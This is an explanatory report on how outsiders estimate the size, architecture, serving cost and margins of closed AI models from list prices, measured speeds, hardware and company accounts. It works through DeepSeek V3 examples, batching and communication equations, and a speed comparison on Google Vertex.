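# Estimating the size, architecture, serving cost and profit margins of closed AI models from public signals

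## What AI companies withhold and what outsiders can observe

A closed AI model is one that customers can use but cannot download. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A customer sends text over the internet, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The company runs the model on its own or rented chips, returns an answer and charges for it. The company normally does not disclose the model's size, measured in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training); its architecture, or how those parameters are arranged; or the cost and profit margin of each request.

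A company that sells access to a closed model still has to post a price, and anyone with an account can time the model's answers. Running a larger model takes more hardware or more time, so researchers, investors and rivals use prices and speeds to estimate the hidden quantities. These estimates are rough, so the usual measure of their accuracy is a ratio called the fold error, which is how many times too high or too low an estimate is. If a model has 200 billion parameters, guesses of 100 billion and 400 billion both have a fold error of 2×.

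### How disclosure stopped

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, 175 billion, in the 2020 paper that introduced the model, but withheld GPT-4's in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as reasons to withhold the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and training compute. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs, or arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, used in training. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model without a public parameter count. The article also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon afterwards compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clocks, which had reached a dead end.

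Other developers also disclosed less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes to the index, which rewrote its indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But individual companies' scores also fell, Meta's by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOPs) but not in 2025.

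*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) describes the parameter counts of the most capable closed models as almost always secret, and suggests a commercial motive, since a known size would let outsiders check what the service costs to run. Yet in the last weeks of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic released data they had long guarded. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, while conceding that the figures would help competitors. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. Neither release reveals model size, because loss measures only how well a model predicts.

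Anthropic has disclosed more about compute. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, some of them much less, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported. Because McCandlish said "most", the largest models may have exceeded that figure. Before that, such facts tended to come out indirectly. Early in 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, published an article on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic told Mollick only afterwards that the model had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOPs and a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer and AI blogger Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's note about it.

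Forecasters need to know a model's size to explain progress. When a new model beats an old one, the gain could come from more parameters, better data or better training methods, and Nikolić points out that nobody can separate these without knowing the size. Size also helps estimate training compute, which some laws use to trigger extra duties. Regulators chose compute because it once tracked capability well. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, puts pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and more pretraining compute reliably meant a stronger model. Later methods, such as long training on reasoning problems and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, have weakened that link. A size estimate can therefore help a regulator judge the scale of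 a company's work much more than what the model can do.

### How a model serves a request

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. It is a convenient example because it is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and count them. It has 671 billion in total.

DeepSeek V3 works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Each token passes through 61 layers, and the model then predicts the next token. In a "dense" model, every token uses every parameter, but DeepSeek V3 is a mixture of experts (MoE). Most of its layers contain 256 parallel blocks of parameters, called experts. In each of these layers, a small router sends each token to eight experts, and every token also uses one shared block. Each token therefore uses only about 37 billion parameters, called the active parameters. Total parameters divided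 by active parameters gives the sparsity, which is about 18 here. Much of the confusion about closed models arises because "size" can mean either the total or the active parameters.

The memory needed to store a model depends on its precision, the number of bytes used for each parameter. DeepSeek V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter (FP8) and about 336 gigabytes at half a byte (FP4). NVIDIA's H200, a common chip for this work, holds 141 gigabytes, so the model has to be split across several chips. Companies use a scale-up system, a group of chips linked tightly enough to serve one model as a single machine. A server with eight H200s is a small scale-up system.

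Suppose a user sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words. In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process all the tokens together. This takes roughly two FLOPs per active parameter per token, or about 740 trillion FLOPs for DeepSeek V3, which has 37 billion active parameters. That is a modest load for eight chips that can each do more than 1,000 trillion FLOPs per second. Prefill also produces the KV cache, a stored record of earlier tokens that the model uses to generate each new one. DeepSeek V3 compresses this record heavily, to about 70 kilobytes per token at two bytes per stored number, or 0.7 gigabytes for the whole prompt. If the user sends the same prompt again with a new question at the end, the company can reuse the stored record and skip most of the prefill.

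In the next phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. The chips now spend more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them. Each new token requires all the active parameters, 37 gigabytes at FP8, plus the user's KV cache. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, limits how fast the chips can fetch this data. An H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second.

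Fetching 37 gigabytes to produce a single token would be wasteful, so companies serve many requests in one pass, and the number of requests is called the batch size. In a dense model, one fetch of the parameters serves the whole batch. In a mixture of experts, different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router in DeepSeek V3 spread tokens evenly and at random, a batch of 100 would leave only about 4 percent of the experts in a layer unused, so the chips would have to fetch nearly the whole model. They would fetch about 17 times as much data as for a single token but produce 100 times as many tokens. Larger batches therefore make each token much cheaper to serve, but each user waits longer for it. The equations linking size to cost all build on this tradeoff.

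Some decoding methods also make it harder to infer a model's size from its speed. With multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek V3 supports, the model predicts several tokens per pass and keeps those that prove correct. In speculative decoding, a related method, a small, fast model predicts the tokens and the large one checks them. Either method can raise the speed users see without changing the model's size, and the gain is larger for predictable text.

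### Prices

The companies publish list prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input, for cached input (prompt text whose KV cache the company still holds) and for output. Willison records them as new models come out. From that log, these are the dollar prices per million tokens for several models at the start of December 2026:

| Model and prompt length | Input | Cached input | Output |
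|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 1.50 | 0.075 | 7.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI), up to 272,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna, longer prompts | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Muse Ember (Meta), up to 200,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| Muse Ember, longer prompts | 0.30 | 0.012 | 1.50 |
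| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic), up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.50 |

A 10,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs 10 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, 8 for the input and 2 for the output. If the whole prompt is in the cache, the total falls to 2.4 cents.

Output costs exactly five times as much as input in every row but one, across four companies whose models and hardware surely differ. This looks more like an industry habit than a measure of anyone's costs, so estimators should be cautious about inferring costs from prices. Gemini 4 Argon shows the problem more clearly. Google sold it at $2 for input and $10 for output until 30 November, and had announced from the start that both prices would double the next day. An estimator who treated price as a direct measure of size would have wrongly concluded that the model doubled in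 size on 1 December.

The price per token also doesn't show how much a job will cost, because some recent models generate far more reasoning tokens than others, and customers pay for this intermediate working as output. At its launch price, Argon cost a fifth as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Willison reports that running the same benchmark tests cost $2,407 with Argon and $5,324 with Astra, so Argon cost a little less than half as much.

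### Speeds and delays

The two most important timings are output speed, the number of output tokens one user receives per second, and time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. TTFT mostly reflects prefill, plus network delay and any time in a queue, and output speed is supposed to reflect decode.

The main public source is Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that explains its procedure in *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Every six hours it sends the same prompts to each service from a Google data centre in the central United States. The prompts are about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens long. It also runs longer tasks in which the model works through several steps with software tools. It publishes the average over the past five days. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards customers' requests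 to many hosts, also publishes each host's prices, delays and speeds, drawn from its customers' real traffic instead of test prompts.

Anyone using these numbers has to check how they were defined on a given date. Until recently, Artificial Analysis measured output speed from the arrival of the first piece of the answer, according to the definitions on its *LLM Performance Leaderboard*. Since 3 November 2026 it has divided the output tokens by the full duration of the request, including TTFT. If a model pauses for two seconds and then produces 100 tokens per second, its speed under the old definition is 100 tokens per second. Under the new one it is 83 for a 1,000-token answer and 50 for a 200-token answer. A formula tuned on the old data would overestimate the model's size if applied to the new figures. Common testing programs also differ on whether to count TTFT. NVIDIA notes that GenAI-Perf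 leaves it out of the average time per token, while LLMPerf includes it.

Even a clean measurement doesn't reveal the batch size or the precision, both of which the company chooses. According to Willison, in October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot offered a "Highspeed" version of its Kimi K3.1 Pro that was two to three times as fast, at twice the price for everything except cached input. Smaller batches would produce this pattern, though Moonshot may have used other means. Artificial Analysis is apparently concerned that hosts could change batch sizes during its tests, because its terms forbid them from giving its test traffic smaller batches than ordinary customers get.

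### Hardware, answers and accounts

Speed indicates a model's size only if the estimator knows which chips the model runs on. Artificial Analysis lists the hosts for each model, which for Claude Opus 4.5 are Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Microsoft Azure. It is harder to find out which chips each host uses. In a video for investors before its stock market listing in November 2026, which Willison transcribed in part, Anthropic said it trains and serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and graphics processors from both NVIDIA and AMD. An outsider timing Claude may therefore be timing any of these four kinds of chip.

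A model's answers also give evidence of its size, because larger models tend to have memorised more. Nikolić uses models' recall of famous books to set a lower bound on their size. Some services have also returned token probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone, but most now return only text.

A company's accounts are the closest thing to direct evidence of its margins, but reading them requires distinguishing API gross margin from company gross margin, which press reports often confuse. API gross margin is the share of revenue from paid requests left after the computing cost of serving them. Company gross margin is the share of all revenue left after everything the company books as cost of revenue, which can include serving free users. A company that earns $100 from its API and spends $30 on computing for those requests has an API gross margin of 70 percent. If it also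 spends $25 on free users, books that as cost of revenue and has no other revenue, its company gross margin is 45 percent.

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and took in 1.72 times as much in revenue, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra cautions that this ratio does not establish a gross margin because the spending covers more than serving customers' requests.

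## How model size and hardware set the cost and speed of an answer

Estimating a model's size from its price or speed requires a theory of how size and hardware determine speed and cost. The simplest is the roofline model, which engineers apply to many kinds of program. It assumes that a job takes as long as the slower of two steps, doing the arithmetic or fetching the data from memory, and ignores everything else. Reiner Pope, who worked on Google's TPU chips and now runs the chip startup MatX, applied it to language models in an April 2026 blackboard lecture, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Reiner Pope – The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*.

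### The time for one pass

During decode, each pass through the model adds one token to every answer in the batch. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds, each user receives 50 tokens per second.

The arithmetic grows with the batch. The chips multiply each request's newest token by all the active parameters, at two FLOPs per parameter:

> compute time = batch size × active parameters × 2 ÷ FLOPs per second

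The chips also have to fetch the parameters from memory. They do this once per pass, however many requests are in the batch, and then fetch each request's KV cache:

> memory time = (bytes of all parameters + batch size × context length × KV bytes per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

Context length is the number of tokens in the conversation so far. The second equation uses total parameters instead of active ones because a large batch uses nearly every expert. Chips can fetch and multiply at the same time, so a pass takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Pope treats the result as a lower bound because it leaves out some of the work.

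At FP8, a server with eight H200s can do about 16,000 trillion FLOPs and read 38.4 trillion bytes per second. When it runs DeepSeek V3 at that precision, fetching all 671 gigabytes of parameters takes 17.5 milliseconds. Each request adds 4.6 microseconds of arithmetic and, if its context is 10,000 tokens long, 18 microseconds of KV cache fetching. For a batch of 400, compute takes 1.9 milliseconds and memory fetching takes 24.8. Memory fetching is slower, so it limits each user to about 40 tokens per second.

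Context length determines whether compute or memory is the limit. On this server, a request with fewer than about 2,500 tokens of context needs more time for arithmetic than for reading its KV cache, so a big enough batch would make compute the limit. With longer contexts, memory is the limit at every batch size. Pope calls the length where the two times match "a really desirable place to be", because neither the arithmetic units nor the memory sits idle. For the same reason, he tries to infer KV cache sizes from the surcharges companies add for long prompts.

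### Cost per token and the break-even batch

Chips cost the same per second whether they serve one request or a thousand. The cost of a token is therefore the time a forward pass takes, multiplied by the cost of the chips per second and divided by the batch size.

Each request needs its own arithmetic and its own KV cache, so those two costs per token stay flat as the batch grows. The cost per token of fetching the parameters falls steeply at first and then levels off, because more requests share one fetch. Total cost per token therefore starts very high and falls towards a floor. Pope estimates that serving requests without batching can cost up to a thousand times more per token. He also uses the floor to explain why a cheap "slow mode" would save customers little. Once the batch is large, the remaining cost is for work that requests can't share.

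Here are the two equations applied to the same server, with 10,000-token contexts and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

| Batch size | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.3 ms | 52 | $0.86 |
| 200 | 21.1 ms | 47 | $0.47 |
| 400 | 24.8 ms | 40 | $0.28 |
| 650 | 29.3 ms | 34 | $0.20 |

The table stops at 650 because the server has no memory left for more KV caches. Over this range the cost falls by a factor of more than four while each user's speed falls by about a third, so a company with enough customers has good reason to run large batches. The savings from larger batches also level off in real systems. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests of WiNGPT, a family of medical models, in which a sixfold increase in simultaneous requests, from 8 to 48, cut the cost by a factor of only 2.6.

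How large should the batch be? Pope looks for the size at which fetching the parameters takes as long as multiplying by them, and ignores the KV cache to keep the algebra simple. Setting the two times equal gives:

> break-even batch = (FLOPs per second ÷ 2) × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

Everything before the last bracket depends on the chip. NVIDIA's H100 can do 2,000 trillion FLOPs per second at FP8 and read 3.3 trillion bytes per second, which makes that part of the formula about 300. Lower precision makes little difference, because halving the bytes per weight usually doubles the FLOPs per second. Pope says the number has stayed fairly stable across three generations of NVIDIA chips. The last bracket is the sparsity, so the break-even batch is roughly 300 times the sparsity.

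Pope estimates a break-even batch of about 2,400 requests for DeepSeek's model, assuming a sparsity of 8 because 32 of 256 experts are active. But DeepSeek V3 sends each token to only 8 of those experts, and its sparsity is about 18, which raises the estimate to about 5,400. Pope adds that companies tend to run two or three times the break-even size because real hardware falls short of its rated performance. The KV cache raises the ideal batch size further, but the eight-H200 server could not hold that many long conversations.

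The break-even batch depends on the model's sparsity but not otherwise on its size, so a dense model with 10 billion parameters and one with a trillion have the same break-even batch on the same chip.

Most large companies can fill a batch of 2,000 requests. At 64 passes per second, Pope calculates that this batch would produce 128,000 tokens per second, which he estimates is about a thousandth of the traffic Google has reported for Gemini. An estimator can reasonably assume large batches for a popular model, but not for one that few people use.

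### How long a pass should take

Pope's rule of thumb is that a pass takes 15 to 20 milliseconds, the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once. That time is the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads about 20 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 15 milliseconds. The memory holds parameters and KV caches, which don't need to be read more than once per token, so a slower pass would bring no benefit.

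This rule of thumb limits how slowly it makes sense to run, so an efficient service generates at least roughly 50 to 65 tokens per second. A pass takes at least as long as fetching the parameters once, which is 17.5 milliseconds in the example above. The rule of thumb varies by chip. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* puts it at 24 milliseconds for the H100, and for the H200 it is 29 milliseconds.

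Pope compares the batching schedule to trains that leave every 20 milliseconds whether or not they are full. A request that just misses one waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next, and the journey takes another 20, so batching adds at most about 40 milliseconds to the first token.

Larger scale-up systems widen the gap between the two limits, because all the linked chips can fetch parameters in parallel. NVIDIA's standard system grew from 8 chips to 72 with the Blackwell generation. A rack of 72 GB200 chips reads about 576 trillion bytes per second, so it could fetch DeepSeek V3's parameters at FP8 in 1.2 milliseconds, while reading the rack's whole memory would take about 24 milliseconds. This simple theory allows the company's choice of batch to change a user's speed by a factor of about 20 on the rack, compared with only 1.7 on eight H200s.

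### Why 2.5 times the speed can cost six times as much

In February 2026 Anthropic launched a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6. Willison recorded prices of $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal rate, for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation states that customers get the same model with the same parameters, so the extra speed must come from how the company serves it.

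Pope attributes most of the difference to batch size, and his equations can produce these numbers. Suppose memory is the limit and a standard pass takes 20 milliseconds, 7.1 to fetch the parameters and 12.9 to fetch KV caches. To run 2.5 times as fast, a pass has to finish in 8 milliseconds. Fetching the parameters still takes 7.1, which leaves 0.9 for KV caches, so the batch has to shrink by a factor of 15. Each pass costs 2.5 times less but serves 15 times fewer people, so the cost per token rises sixfold.

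In general, if *w* is the share of a standard pass spent fetching parameters, the same steps give:

> cost multiple for 2.5× speed = (1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − 2.5*w*)

The multiple is very sensitive to *w*. It is 2 when *w* is 25 percent and 6 when *w* is 36 percent. At 40 percent, the extra speed would be impossible at any price, because the parameters alone would use up the whole pass.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.8, it cut the price of fast mode from six times the standard price to twice, at the same 2.5× speed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) dates the launch to 28 May 2026. Fable 5.2, released in November, has the same terms (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A drop in *w* from 36 to 25 percent would explain the cut. Newer hardware, lower precision, a smaller model or a decision to accept a thinner margin could each have caused the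 cut, and an outsider can't tell which from the price change alone.

Measurements on DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with the same design as V3, show how steep the tradeoff can be. They come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that runs the open-source benchmark InferenceX. *InferenceX v2* (Dylan Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes the benchmark as running continuously across hundreds of chips. The figures below, from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, are for R1 at FP4 on a rack of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Requests have about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the cost is per million tokens, input and output combined.

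| Tokens per second for each user | Time per token | Simultaneous requests | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10.5 ms | about 690 | $0.052 |
| 167 | 6.0 ms | about 181 | $0.135 |
| 240 | 4.2 ms | about 23 | $0.667 |

Going from 95 to 240 tokens per second, about 2.5 times as fast, raises the cost 13-fold. The first part of that increase, to 1.8 times the speed, raises the cost only 2.6-fold. If the standard service is slow and heavily batched, a fast mode can therefore be profitable at a premium that would lose money if the standard service were already fast.

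Smaller batches or more aggressive speculative decoding could explain the speed of Anthropic's fast mode. The programmer Goedecke first argued in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* that fast-mode customers save time by not waiting for a batch to fill, but he corrected this after a reader pointed out that the wait delays only the first token. He still thinks small batches are the most likely cause. He also reports a second reader's suggestion that Anthropic uses more aggressive speculative decoding, which would mean guessing further ahead, discarding more wrong guesses, and charging for the wasted work. Anthropic's documentation fits either explanation. Fast mode mainly speeds up output tokens, not the time to first token. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, fast and standard requests could not share cached prompts, which suggests that they ran on separate groups of servers.

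Different hardware can increase speed much further. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that produces up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed, on chips from Cerebras. These chips are more than 50 times the area of an H100 and keep data in fast on-chip memory, so they spend much less time waiting for parameters. OpenAI also sells a fast mode for the same model, at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. An estimator who took the 750 tokens per second for an NVIDIA figure would greatly underestimate the model's size.

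### Communication between chips

The times in the InferenceX table rise almost linearly with the number of requests, as the memory equation predicts. Extrapolated to zero requests, the line gives about 4 milliseconds, but a full GB300 rack should be able to fetch the model's parameters at FP4 in about 0.6 milliseconds. Pope's two equations don't explain the remaining time.

Erdil (2025) argues in *Inference economics of language models*, an Epoch AI paper, that the missing time is mostly communication. When chips share the work on one matrix, each computes a partial result. The chips must add these results together, in an operation called an all-reduce, before they can start the next step. An all-reduce takes time even when there is almost no data to send, because the chips have to start the operation and signal one another. According to Epoch AI, one common method takes 30 microseconds to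 combine a single byte on an eight-chip H100 server.

A standard layer needs four of these steps, so a 61-layer model like DeepSeek's needs 244 per pass, and each must wait for the previous one to finish. Erdil's formula for the fastest method gives about 16 microseconds per step when 72 chips sit in one system, plus 4 microseconds to launch each piece of work on the chip. The total is 4.8 milliseconds per pass, about the size of the unexplained time in the InferenceX data. The close match is partly luck, because Erdil took his delays from H100 systems, his formula assumes a different way of dividing the model among chips, and SemiAnalysis may have used multi-token prediction in some tests.

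Communication changes the advice about adding hardware. In the simple roofline model, twice as many chips fetch the parameters in half the time, so speed could keep rising indefinitely. Once chips have to coordinate, every extra chip makes each all-reduce slower. Erdil captures this for dense models with short contexts:

> time per token = layers × 4 × hop time × 2(√chips − 1) + parameter bytes ÷ (chips × bandwidth)

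The hop time is how long a signal takes to pass between neighbouring chips, about 1 microsecond. The square root appears because engineers slice each matrix along both dimensions, so only about √chips of them take part in any one all-reduce. The first term grows with the number of chips and the second shrinks, which means that some number of chips is fastest. Calculus gives that number, and substituting it back gives the shortest possible time:

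> fastest number of chips = (parameter bytes ÷ bandwidth ÷ (layers × 4 × hop time))^(2/3)
>
> shortest time per token ≈ 3 × (layers × 4 × hop time)^(2/3) × (parameter bytes ÷ bandwidth)^(1/3)

Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B, for example, is a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. At two bytes per parameter it occupies 140 gigabytes, which one H100 could read in 42 milliseconds. The 320 all-reduces take 0.32 milliseconds per hop in total. The ratio of the two times is about 133, and raising it to the power of two thirds gives 26 chips. With 26 chips, a token takes about 4.3 milliseconds, or 234 tokens per second. The chips spend 2.6 of those milliseconds communicating and 1.6 reading memory.

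Erdil's two best-known results follow from the last equation. The first is that doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20 percent, because bandwidth appears under a cube root. The second is that a dense model's time per token grows with the square root of its parameter count, so a model with four times the parameters runs at about half the speed. Parameters also appear under a cube root, but larger models have more layers, and in dense models the number of layers grows roughly as the fourth root of the parameter count. Combining the two effects gives an exponent of one half (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4).

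Erdil tested the square-root law on Google's PaLM models. Google researchers had published best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Based on the smallest model's time, the law predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. For Llama models on NVIDIA chips, starting from 400 tokens per second at 8 billion parameters, it predicts 135 at 70 billion and 56 at 405 billion, consistent with the leading providers' speeds at the time. Erdil also ran a rough test of the cube-root law. Groq's chips have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100, so the law predicts that they should be about 2.9 times as fast. Groq's measured speed was 2 to 3 times that of the fastest NVIDIA provider.

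These are good results for such a simple formula, but they come from open dense models at short context lengths. Erdil also cautions that the formula leaves out several effects that seem to cancel one another, and they might not cancel for a closed model with a different design. Estimating a model's size from its speed also magnifies errors, because reversing the square root means squaring the speed, so a 1.4× error in speed becomes a 2× error in size.

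### The frontier of speed against cost

Erdil's full model drops most of these simplifications. It accounts for mixtures of experts, including the experts that a small batch leaves unused. It also counts the attention arithmetic, which compares each new token with the earlier ones. Pope leaves this out as small, but it is not small for DeepSeek V3, because the design that compresses the model's KV cache also adds arithmetic. At 10,000 tokens of context, Erdil's formula gives about 160 billion FLOPs per new token for attention, against 74 billion for the parameters. Including attention would triple the compute time for a batch of 400 on the eight-H200 server to about 6 milliseconds, still well below the memory time.

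To find the best ways to serve a given AI model on a given chip, a program then tries many combinations of batch size, number of chips and methods of dividing the work. For each combination, it calculates the time and chip-seconds per token, then multiplies the chip-seconds by a rental price, usually $2 per chip per hour, to get the cost. It discards any setup that another beats on both speed and cost. The remaining setups form a curve, the Pareto frontier, on which a company can gain speed only by paying more.

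To predict where on that curve companies will operate, Erdil assumes that customers value a token in proportion to its speed raised to some power, and choose the service with the most value per dollar. A power of about 3 fitted market data best, though some of the paper's tables use 4. For DeepSeek V3 at FP8, Erdil predicts that a group of 54 H100s will serve 247 requests at 116 tokens per second each, for $1.10 per million tokens.

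That batch is far smaller than Pope's break-even figure of thousands. Pope's figure is the batch size at which the time spent fetching parameters stops mattering, while Erdil considers customers who will pay for faster answers. Each added request also increases the data sent between chips, which is another reason for fast services to keep batches small. Estimates that use the break-even batch size will therefore tend to understate the cost of a fast service.

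A frontier can also reveal techniques that a company hasn't announced. The leading provider of Llama 3 70B offered a combination of speed and price that Erdil's frontier ruled out, even at 8-bit precision, so he concluded that it was using speculative decoding or something like it. If the small model proposes four tokens at a time and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the large model produces about three tokens per pass. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3.1 405B, speculative decoding raises the speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second with little change in cost. An outsider who applied the square-root law without knowing about speculative decoding would estimate the model at a quarter of its actual size.

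### What an outsider has to assume

For a closed model, an estimator has to guess the parameter count, layer count and KV bytes per token, as well as the company's chip, batch size, precision, utilisation and rental price.

The choice of chip has the largest effect on cost. SemiAnalysis compares DeepSeek R1 on GB200 racks and on older H100s at three matched speeds. The H100s cost 7, 16 and 20 times as much per token at the three speeds, even though an H100 is cheaper by the hour ($1.17 against $1.86). Batch size has the next largest effect, fourfold in the eight-H200 example and 13-fold in the GB300 measurements.

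Precision has a smaller effect. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens and raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens per second. Utilisation covers both how close the chips get to their rated performance and how much of the day they have customers. Erdil assumes the chips achieve 70 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 75 percent of their rated bandwidth. If they also stand idle half the time, the cost per token doubles. Cost is proportional to the rental price, so replacing Erdil's $2 an hour for an H100 with $1.17, SemiAnalysis's estimate of what a very large cloud company pays to own and run one, lowers every cost figure by about 40 percent.

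The assumptions that matter most for estimating a model's size differ from those that matter most for estimating its cost. Suppose an outsider sees 40 tokens per second from an unidentified model that is actually DeepSeek V3, running at FP8 on eight H200s with 400 requests per batch and 10,000-token contexts. If the outsider guesses all of this setup correctly, the memory equation gives 671 billion parameters. A guess of 100 requests per batch gives 880 billion, and a guess of 650 gives about 500 billion. Misjudging the batch by a factor of four would triple the estimated cost but changes the estimated size by only about 1.3×. Precision has a larger effect because the equation gives the model's size in bytes, so assuming FP4 doubles the estimate to 1.34 trillion parameters. Assuming a rack of 72 GB200s, with everything else correct, gives about 14 trillion, enough to fill the rack's entire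 memory.

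## Estimating size from output speed and serving hardware

Calculating a model's size directly from its speed requires guessing the chip, the batch size and the precision. Some estimators try to avoid this by timing open-weight models on the same cloud service as the closed one. They use the open models' known sizes to work out how fast the service processes parameters, then assume the same rate for the closed model.

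### The comparison method

The Substack post *Estimating the Size of Claude Opus 4.5/4.6* (2026) uses Google Vertex, a cloud service that hosts Claude alongside several Chinese open-weight models. The starting assumption is that the chips fetch each active parameter once for every token a user receives, which gives:

> reading rate = output speed × active parameters × bytes per parameter

DeepSeek V3.1 has 37 billion active parameters, the same as V3, and ran at 117 tokens per second on Vertex, which is 4.3 trillion bytes per second at FP8. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 32 billion active parameters and ran at 132 tokens per second, which gives 4.2 trillion. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking ran at 187 tokens per second. The post derives a reading rate of 4.0 to 4.5 trillion bytes per second from these three reference models.

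Opus 4.6 ran at 43 tokens per second. Dividing the reading rate by that speed gives 93 to 105 gigabytes per token, which is about 100 billion active parameters at FP8 or about 200 billion at FP4.

The last step is to multiply the active parameters by a sparsity (the ratio of total to active parameters) taken from open models. Sparsity is about 11 for GLM-4.7, 18 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 31 for Kimi K2. At sparsities of 10 to 30, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have 1 to 3 trillion in total.

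Kimi K2 Thinking fits the post's range less well than the other two. It has 32 billion active parameters, so its reading rate would be 6.0 trillion bytes per second at FP8 and 3.0 trillion at FP4. Moonshot released it in mixed precision, with half a byte per parameter for the experts and two bytes for the rest. Its reading rate falls within that range only if the average is about 0.7 bytes per parameter.

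The same arithmetic gives a similar answer on Amazon Bedrock, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. Bedrock ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 5.1 billion active parameters at about half a byte each, at 1,748 tokens per second, or 4.5 trillion bytes per second. Opus 4.5 ran there at 57 tokens per second, which implies reading about 78 gigabytes per token. However, a single H200 serving one user could read gpt-oss-120b's active parameters only about 1,900 times per second at best. To reach 1,748 tokens per second, a service would need tiny batches, special hardware or heavy speculative decoding, and Amazon is unlikely to serve Opus that way at its standard price.

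### Whether speed follows active or total parameters

The 4.0 to 4.5 trillion bytes per second inferred from these speeds is one user's share of a machine's memory bandwidth, because the machine is also reading experts and KV caches for other users. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the theoretical bandwidth of a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips as 64 trillion bytes per second, about 15 times as much.

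With a large batch, though, the chips read almost the whole model from memory on every pass. For DeepSeek V3.1 at FP8, that is 671 gigabytes, compared with the 37 used in the comparison method. At 117 passes per second, the chips would have to read 79 terabytes per second, more than the B200 server can. Vertex must therefore be using more chips, lower precision, smaller batches or several tokens per pass.

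If fetching the whole model limited output speed, speed should fall as total parameters rise. The three reference models allow a rough test. The table assumes FP8 for DeepSeek and GLM, and about 575 gigabytes for Kimi, which uses mixed precision. GLM has about 355 billion total parameters.

| Model on Vertex | Tokens per second | Reading rate, active parameters | Reading rate, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
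| DeepSeek V3.1 | 117 | 4.3 TB/s | 79 TB/s |
| GLM-4.7 | 132 | 4.2 TB/s | 47 TB/s |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 187 | 3.0 to 6.0 TB/s | 108 TB/s |

The last column varies by a factor of 2.3, but it would be constant if total parameters set the speed. GLM-4.7 was 13 percent faster than DeepSeek V3.1, close to the 16 percent that their active parameter counts predict. Total parameters would predict nearly twice the speed, because GLM-4.7 has about half as many.

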